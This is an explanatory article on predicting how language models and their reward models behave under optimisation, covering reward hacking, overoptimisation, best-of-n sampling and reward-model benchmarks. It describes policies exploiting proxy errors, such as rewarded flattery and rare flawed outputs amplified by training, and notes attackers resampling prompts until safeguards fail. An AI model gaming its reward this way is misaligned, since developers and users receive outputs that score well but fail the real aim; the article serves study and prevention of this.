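# Evaluating AI models and their rewards in the regions that optimisation will reach

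## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail after further training?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually train it in stages, first to predict text from the web and other sources, then to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Many of the later stages use a reward, which is a score for the model's outputs, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more common. Developers test both the model and the reward along the way, using outputs that the model produces at the time or that someone has collected for testing. Further training changes which outputs the model produces, so an output that was rare in the tests can become the usual one. The methods described here try to find out in advance how a model and its reward will behave on the outputs that training will favour.

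### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Given a prompt (the text that a user or a test supplies), a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call this rule the policy. In statistical terms, the prompt is a covariate and the response is a draw from a distribution that depends on it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. In the simplest case it is one prompt and one response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but an agent that uses tools may take many steps in a single rollout.

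In each iteration of reinforcement learning, the policy produces rollouts, the reward scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make better-scoring rollouts more probable. The starting policy is the model before the first iteration, and the optimised policy is the model after the last.

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward. It can compare the model's answer to a sum with the correct whole number, or run a suite of tests on the model's code. No such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number that fits these choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that if response A scores d points above response B, an annotator prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). A gap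 of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Developers can also have a language model, called a judge, grade outputs directly, often against a reference answer.

Tests and rewards are stand-ins for what the developer wants. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The gold reward is the score that represents the real aim, and researchers use it to check the proxy. Human judgement is an expensive and inconsistent gold reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore introduced an experimental setup that replaces the human with a large reward model. This model labels the preference data used to train a smaller proxy, and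 experimenters can measure both scores at every stage of optimisation.

They plotted the gold score against a measure of how far the policy had moved, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take outputs from the new policy q, find for each the logarithm of its probability under q divided by its probability under the old policy p, and average:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

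With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that drops half of its old probability mass and doubles the rest has moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats. The measure is asymmetric. It grows large when very rare outputs become common, but increases comparatively little when old outputs disappear.

As the KL divergence grows, the proxy and gold rewards both rise at first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the early rise in gold reward as growth with the square root of the divergence. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

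The related term "reward hacking" means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the designer intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, calling a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that this condition holds only for a proxy equal to the true reward up to scaling. They instead call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and say that hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving,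 but the correlation breaks down once reinforcement learning optimises speed, and commutes end up longer than before.

### What will the policy do, and what will the reward pay for?

An evaluator can therefore test the policy or the reward. To test the policy, the evaluator samples outputs from the model and checks them against the gold reward. To test the reward, the evaluator takes a set of outputs from any source and checks whether the proxy ranks or accepts them as the gold reward would. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction, sorting the method's failures into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy.

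Either test can mislead when used alone. A clean result for the starting policy shows that bad outputs are rare now, but not whether the reward will encourage them. A test of the reward may find dozens of worthless strings that a judge accepts, most of which the policy would never produce. Good average agreement between the proxy and gold rewards is not enough either, because the average gives almost no weight to outputs that the starting policy seldom produces. The definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose allows the proxy and true reward to differ by any amount on those outputs. How much this matters depends on how training changes small probabilities, which can be calculated exactly for the most common form of training.

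### What training does to a small probability

Suppose first that the algorithm simply maximises the expected reward. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy then puts all its probability on the one output with the highest reward, or divides it among the outputs that tie. This happens even if the reward is perfect. Developers usually restrain the algorithm by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy, and Lambert reports that most implementations of training from human feedback still did so in 2026. For a single prompt, with p as the starting policy, q as the policy to be found and r(y) as the proxy reward of output y, the quantity to maximise is

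Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The number β is a price: how much reward the policy has to gain to justify moving by one nat.

The solution takes a few lines, which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring model outputs to individual users, sets out in full. The probabilities q(y) must add up to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to that condition, differentiate with respect to each q(y), and set the result to zero:

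r(y) − β · ( log( q(y) / p(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) · exp( (λ − β) / β ). The last factor is the same for every output, so it can only serve to make the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z leaves

q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one optimal policy. Under that policy, the probability of each output is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The algebra is the same whatever the source of the reward, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result for both human preferences and automatically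 checked answers.

Dividing the formula for one output, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

q(a) / q(b) = ( p(a) / p(b) ) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

The odds between two outputs change by a factor that is exponential in the difference between their rewards. Sampling the starting policy more often does nothing of the kind. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 keeps that probability whether a tester draws a thousand samples or a million. Training multiplies it. (Best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward, also shifts probability towards high scores, without changing the model at all.)

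The formula describes an ideal end point that real algorithms only approximate. Language models give every possible sequence a probability above zero, so the formula rules nothing out, but an actual run can reinforce only what it samples. Even a modest run, however, can sample rare outputs several times. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model for 300 steps with 256 responses in each, which is modest by current standards but still gives 76,800 samples. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about eight times even without reinforcement. Whether that is enough for training to start making the output more likely depends on the run.

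Lyu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, as some developers do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting policy can produce at all. With no penalty, how far the policy moves from its starting point depends mostly on the length and step size of the run.

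### One flawed output in ten thousand

Suppose the starting policy gives a particular flawed response to a prompt with probability 1 in 10,000. Every other response is acceptable and earns the same proxy reward, while the flawed one earns 10β more. A tester who samples 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw (0.9999^1,000).

After the tilt, the flawed output's weight is 0.0001 × exp(10), or about 2.2, and all the other outputs together weigh 0.9999. The flawed output therefore makes up 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%, of what the optimised policy produces. If an acceptable response has a gold reward of 1 and the flawed one has 0, the average gold reward has dropped from nearly 1 to 0.31, while the average proxy reward has risen.

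The result is very sensitive to the size of the error:

| Over-score of the flawed output | Factor by which its weight grows | Share of the optimised policy's outputs | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0 nats |
| 5β | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| 7β | 1,097 | 9.9% | 0.59 nats |
| 10β | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 nats |
| 12β | 162,755 | 94% | 8.5 nats |

In this example, the flawed output makes up half of all responses when its over-score equals β times the logarithm of 9,999, or about 9.2β. An output with a probability of one in a million needs an over-score of 13.8β, and one with a probability of one in a billion needs 20.7β. The over-score needed grows only with the logarithm of the flaw's rarity, so making the flaw a thousand times rarer raises it by about 6.9β. In practice, acceptable responses also differ in reward, and a good one with a high score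 would compete for the same probability, so these shares should not be used to forecast how any particular model will behave.

An over-score of 10β can be a modest error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used the common default β of 0.05 in its language-model experiments, which makes 10β half a point of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with that error predicts that annotators prefer the flawed output to an ordinary one 62% of the time. Averaged over the starting policy's outputs, the squared error is 0.000025, too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, in a mathematical model of reward learning, that a small prediction error on the starting distribution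 does not by itself guarantee a good tilted policy, because the exponential weighting can amplify mild errors where the reward is high.

Repeated training adds to the effect. Developers often train in rounds and measure the KL penalty in each round from the latest version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds against the same reward have the same ideal end point as a single round with β divided by k. So a flaw over-scored by 5β would appear in 1.5% of outputs after one round and 69% after two. A team that tested after the first round and found the rate tolerable would have learned little about the rate after the second. The equivalence holds only asymptotically. In the paper's experiments, the proxy reward behaved as predicted, but resetting the reference model gave a clearly higher true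 reward than lowering β, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as its end point.

A larger β would keep the flaw rare, but it would also suppress the improvements that training is meant to produce, and it would not correct the reward's mistakes. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement-learning experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably raise the gold score at that distance.

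### Three gaps between a test and later behaviour

People often say that a model failed "out of distribution" or "at scale" without saying which of three different things happened.

A flaw that a test missed can appear later because someone drew more samples from the same policy. If the starting policy in the example is released unchanged and answers that prompt a million times, it will produce about 100 flawed outputs, even though the test found none. The chance of catching the flaw rises predictably with the size of the test, and about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

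A model can also fail because the prompts changed. Users ask things that the testers did not think of, and the policy's responses to those prompts may be worse. The distribution of responses to any given prompt has not changed, though, so testers can make progress by collecting prompts that are more like the ones users send.

Optimisation changes the distribution of a model's responses, even if the prompts are the same as those in the test. The proxy's errors help determine the direction of this change, because training on the proxy rewards over-scored outputs. A policy that drifted for an unrelated reason would reach those outputs only by accident. In the example, 30,000 samples from the starting policy would probably reveal the flaw, but they would suggest a rate near 1 in 10,000, which is correct for that policy and too low by a factor of almost 7,000 for the optimised one.

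More data of the old kind does not close this gap. Ackermann and colleagues explain why for reward models. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, and training it on comparisons between the starting policy's outputs makes it accurate mainly on those outputs. Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the best fit for those outputs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs. In their toy problem, an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network ranks pairs of actions well at first, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward gets worse after an initial improvement. To correct for this, they give more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs.

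Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. In overoptimisation, according to Lambert, the policy improves on the proxy for new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy has diverged from the goal. Scores on a held-out set will therefore rise steadily throughout if they come from the same proxy.

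### How to judge a method that promises to look ahead

A method predicts a failure only if it produces a forecast before training begins and the forecast then matches what happens in training. Explaining a failure afterwards is easier, because the evaluator can see what the policy now produces and confirm that the judge accepts it. But many judges accept many bad outputs, and most of those never take over a training run. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 suspect patterns and how often the judge accepted it, then recorded a prediction. In three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern, they correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first.

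This standard is stricter than the one evaluation papers usually apply. A benchmark may separate good reward models from bad ones on a fixed set of outputs, and an automated attack may find an input with an absurdly high score. These findings describe the reward, but they don't show what a policy will do after training on it until somebody runs the training and compares. The comparison also needs a simpler baseline forecast, since a method that does no better than the judge's error rate adds nothing. In the four runs with a blocked pattern, the error rate alone did not identify any of the flaws that training exploited first. The comparison must also include runs in which nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a method that always predicts failure would appear accurate.

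## How much optimisation does best-of-n sampling imitate?

Training runs are expensive, so evaluators look for ways to test a reward under optimisation without training a model. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, in which the evaluator takes the response that the proxy reward scores highest out of n and checks it against the gold reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for a summarisation model with 6.7 billion parameters. They describe best-of-n as in effect a mildly optimised policy that needs no training.

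Best-of-n sampling has other uses. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Some reward-model benchmarks use the same format, and attackers resample a prompt until a model's safeguards fail.

### How far selection moves the policy

Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, measured by the starting policy's probability. A single draw is then equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for a single draw, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

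KL = ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.9 nats. Once n is large, each extra nat takes almost three times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that two draws never coincide or tie. Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if every response has a probability below about 5 in a billion. Long answers usually meet that condition easily, but short factual ones do not. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose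 even at n of about 20. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Ties have a similar effect, which matters for pass/fail rewards. If a quarter of the starting policy's programs pass the test suite and the evaluator picks at random among those, the divergence levels off at log 4 (about 1.4 nats) as n grows.

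Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, because a response can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it. The KL figure does not show this limit. The table applies the limit to a flawed response that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 tries and that the proxy ranks above all others.

| n | KL divergence by the formula | Share of selected responses that have the flaw |
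|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 0.16% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 99.8% |

(In the last row the true divergence is nearer 9.2 nats, because the flawed response wins almost every time and repeated draws of it add nothing.)

Unlike best-of-n, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the score differences. When the proxy over-scored the same flaw by 10β and all other responses tied, the flaw appeared in 69% of the outputs at a divergence of 5.7 nats. Best-of-1,000 has about the same nominal divergence, but the flaw appears in less than 10% of its outputs because selection uses only the order of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets an evaluator compare metrics with different units. It is a drawback for predicting the effects of training, which responds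 to the size of the proxy's error.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that a variant of best-of-n closely approximates the ideal tilted policy. The variant, best-of-Poisson, sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. At the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's. The result assumes that proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator can arrange this by replacing each score with its percentile, but doing so erases the outliers that an exponential tilt would amplify. Policies can also differ even when their summary statistics agree. In an example with three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the tilted policy had almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, although they could assign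 quite different probabilities to the responses.

### One pool of samples for every value of n

An evaluator usually wants the whole curve of gold reward against n, but drawing fresh groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on would waste most of the samples. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web, gives a better method. The evaluator draws N responses to a prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and sorts them by proxy reward from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). For each n, the evaluator then takes the response with the highest proxy reward in every possible group of n from this pool and averages the gold rewards of these responses.

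There is no need to list the groups. The response in position i wins a group exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. So the estimate is

gold(n) = Σ gold(Sᵢ) · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2 there are six pairs. The top response wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, and the evaluator averages it over many prompts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopted the same estimator.

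The weights also show which responses most need human labels. With a pool of 1,000 and n = 100, the 50 highest-ranked responses carry more than 99% of the weight. When n equals the pool size N, the top-ranked response carries all of it, so the right-hand end of the curve is noisy unless there are many prompts.

The gold reward can fail too. The *WebGPT* team used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, to stand in for human judgement. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected it to become too optimistic at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors as well.

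### Testing a metric by optimising it

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare four ways of scoring summaries of Reddit posts. One was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. The other three were reward models trained on human comparisons. For each scoring method, they selected the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, then asked people whether they preferred it to the reference.

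When best-of-n sampling selected summaries by ROUGE, their quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower preference rate, than when it selected them by any of the reward models. ROUGE's weakness was less clear from how often it agreed with human labellers. It agreed with them about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. Measuring the second figure required that trained model, while the best-of-n test needed only the starting policy.

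They also added comparisons involving summaries selected by best-of-n to the training data for later reward models, which gave those models some examples from the high-scoring region.

### The overoptimisation laws of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plotted the results of this kind of test as curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models of the GPT-3 generation, so their results are old, but later work still starts from them. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

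With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average score set to zero, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy (b is unrelated to the penalty β). In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets the later damage. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the starting policy's score at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of training.

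Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. It therefore extrapolated from weaker to stronger best-of-n optimisation. The proxy score was harder to model than the gold score.

Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every size, and only *b* changed, shrinking as the proxy grew. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, which four passes over the same data did not.

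A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, each extra point of proxy reward would bring a fixed fraction of a point of gold, equal to the gold variance divided by the proxy's variance. Gold would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. So either the errors have a different distribution, such as one with heavier tails, or the relation between proxy and gold changes in the region that optimisation reaches. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the second was mainly responsible.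 Their example is a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and it still won at n = 1,000. At n = 30,000 the winner was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold reward in these experiments is itself a model with errors, so the laws describe how far one reward model can substitute for another.

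### Selection and training at the same reward

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference. Their final policies were 14 and 18 nats from the starting model, and their best-of-512 policy was 5.2 nats away. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 3 million samples per prompt to reach 14 nats and nearly 180 million to reach 18.

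However, equal distances don't imply equal amounts of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also move the scores a lot while adding little divergence.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when their results are plotted against proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues found that at the same average reward, people judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found broadly similar curves, but reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. An evaluator who used the best-of-n curve to forecast training would therefore overestimate the gold score at a given proxy score early on, and underestimate the peak gold score.

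### What theory says about very large n

Theorists have since asked how bad best-of-n can get as n grows. They measure regret, the gap in true reward between the selected response and what a better policy would have produced. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound with two parts. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

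regret ≤ C/n + √n · ε

Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs, and C measures how rarely the starting policy produces the responses that the better policy would give. The first term shrinks as n grows because more draws make a good response more likely. The second grows because selection can multiply the probability of any response by up to n. The mean squared error on selected responses can therefore be up to n times that on unselected ones, and taking the square root gives √n · ε.

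The flaw that appears once in 10,000 responses and earns half a point too much gives a small ε of 0.005, but the second term grows from 0.02 at n = 16 to 0.16 at n = 1,000 and 0.5 at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret grows at this rate, so a better proof could not remove the term in general. They warn that in practice it may be impossible to know at what n the damage begins, particularly for an individual prompt.

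Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derived a bound that stays finite however large n becomes. This is compatible with the result of Huang and colleagues, who fix only the average error, so for each n there can be a reward model with a rarer and larger mistake. Aminian and colleagues fix the largest error, which limits the harm any mistake can do. But their bound multiplies that error by a factor that grows as the top-scoring responses become rarer. If the starting policy produces the truly best response once in a million tries, the factor is at least 1,000, and the bound rules out very little.

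Average quality under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward, but the theorem as stated has simple counterexamples. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward, together with the top 0.01%, and all others are worthless. The chance of selecting a good one is 40% at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and 95% at n = 30,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold when true quality, plotted against proxy rank, rises and then falls just once. An evaluator can't assume this about ranks that nobody has sampled, so seeing the curve turn once doesn't rule out another turn. The gold score for the sponge riddle, for example, changed direction more than once.

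### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If the reward's errors are concentrated in rare responses, the selection rule can give those responses less weight. Soft best-of-n does this crudely, by choosing randomly among the n candidates with higher probability for higher scores. Aminian and colleagues tested it with a small language model, using a language-model judge as the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

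Huang and colleagues designed a method that makes the probability of a response grow linearly with its reward above a threshold, rather than exponentially as in the usual tilt. Its guarantee does not weaken as n increases. In their experiments on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but levelled off under their method.

Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) object that this approach treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a penalty from its reward. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, selection by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best n and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty,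 accuracy was 82.6% at its best n and 81.1% at n = 512.

They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other domains. There the reward model's accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at n = 512. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response gave 22.1%, twice the 11.0% from combining reward and penalty, so the reward was lowering accuracy at that n. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from catching format errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, it demoted a wrong answer that had also ignored the required format.

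All these corrections rely on a fixed starting policy to define what is familiar. A trained policy produces its own typical responses, and these experiments do not show whether the penalty would still work if a policy were trained against it.

### A test that can fail a reward but cannot clear it

When the gold reward falls as n grows, the proxy overrates some responses that the starting policy already produces. Training starts from the same policy, so it will sample those responses too. A developer who sees the gold reward start to fall at n = 16 has good reason to fix the proxy before paying for a training run.

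A curve that keeps rising is much weaker evidence. It covers responses that the starting policy produces about once in n tries, whereas training can reach responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. Suppose the proxy rewards every flattering sentence in a 20-sentence reply, while readers like some flattery but dislike replies with more than ten flattering sentences. Under the starting policy, each sentence independently has a one-in-ten chance of being flattering. The best of 1,000 replies will usually contain seven or eight flattering sentences, and readers will approve.

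Training can move a policy further than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Training first favours replies with three flattering sentences over replies with two, which makes replies with four or five common enough to be reinforced. If the rate reaches nine sentences in ten, the typical reply has 18 flattering sentences. That policy is 35 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-n would need about 4 million billion samples per prompt to move as far.

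Best-of-n is therefore a low-compute way to screen for rewards that break under mild optimisation. It is most informative when the evaluator plots gold reward against proxy reward and draws no conclusions about proxy scores higher than those selection reached. It does not predict which flaw training will exploit, or when. The advance prediction of 2022 covered only best-of-n, and the comparisons with reinforcement learning were made after the training runs had finished.

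## Do reward-model benchmarks pick the reward that trains the best model?

Best-of-n sampling optimises mildly against a reward. Reward-model benchmarks involve no optimisation, so they need less compute. The evaluator runs the reward model on a fixed set of responses and compares its scores with known preferences. Developers often use the rankings to choose a reward model before a training run, which works only if the top-ranked reward models also produce better policies. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by optimising policies against many reward models and comparing the outcomes with the benchmark scores.

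### What ranking accuracy measures

A typical benchmark item has a prompt, one preferred response and one or more rejected responses. Ranking accuracy is the share of items in which the reward model gives the preferred response the highest score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy with one rejected response and 25% with three.

The benchmark counts only the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives a good response 2.0 and a bad one 2.1, while another gives them 2.0 and 9.0. Both models lose the same credit, but under the exponential tilt with β = 1, the first error raises the odds of the bad response relative to the good one by 11%, and the second multiplies them by about 1,100.

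Accuracy also depends on which responses the benchmark contains. The flaw that occurs in one of every 10,000 of the starting policy's responses would appear in about one of every 5,000 random pairs of those responses, so a reward model that misranked every such pair would lose 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models of varying quality by flipping different shares of the labels in one preference dataset. They used each in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They optimised the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each reward, once by best-of-n and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

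Their outcome measure is the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold reward with identical settings. If training the policy on the gold reward raises that reward by 2 points, and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Accuracy is therefore useful but not enough to identify the best proxy. For PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would have if it always ranked second. Proxies with similar accuracy also produced quite different outcomes.

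Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not explain the fall in gold reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed, but it gives a simple model of what accuracy would have to capture. Let s be the noise's standard deviation divided by the gold reward's. Wen and colleagues express accuracy under these assumptions as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a closed form:

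accuracy = 1 − arctan(s) / π

Each extra point of proxy reward then brings 1/(1 + s²) points of gold reward. That is about 0.2 points at 65% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.8 at 85%. If all errors were of this kind, we could pick the best reward model by accuracy alone.

This model does not explain some outliers in the best-of-n results. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger. But when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first case.

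The most informative test pairs also differed between best-of-n and PPO. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the preferred responses came from the middle and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive test sets paired responses near the top with responses from the middle. They attribute this to PPO optimising harder and so reaching higher-ranked responses, where the proxy and gold rewards need to agree.

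Taking the test responses from the model to be optimised did not consistently raise the correlation. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised it for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but the extra responses gave no significant advantage when the total number of human comparisons was fixed.

These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model. All ten reward models shared a base model and a dataset, and differed mainly in the amount of random label noise in their training data. Reward models from different developers are more likely to differ in systematic ways, such as a bias towards long answers, and two such models can have the same accuracy for different reasons.

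### Benchmarks checked against optimised policies

Most reward-model benchmarks report only accuracy, but researchers have also compared three with downstream results. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared their benchmark, RMB, with the results of best-of-n sampling. For Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine policies, each using a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the policies' answers.

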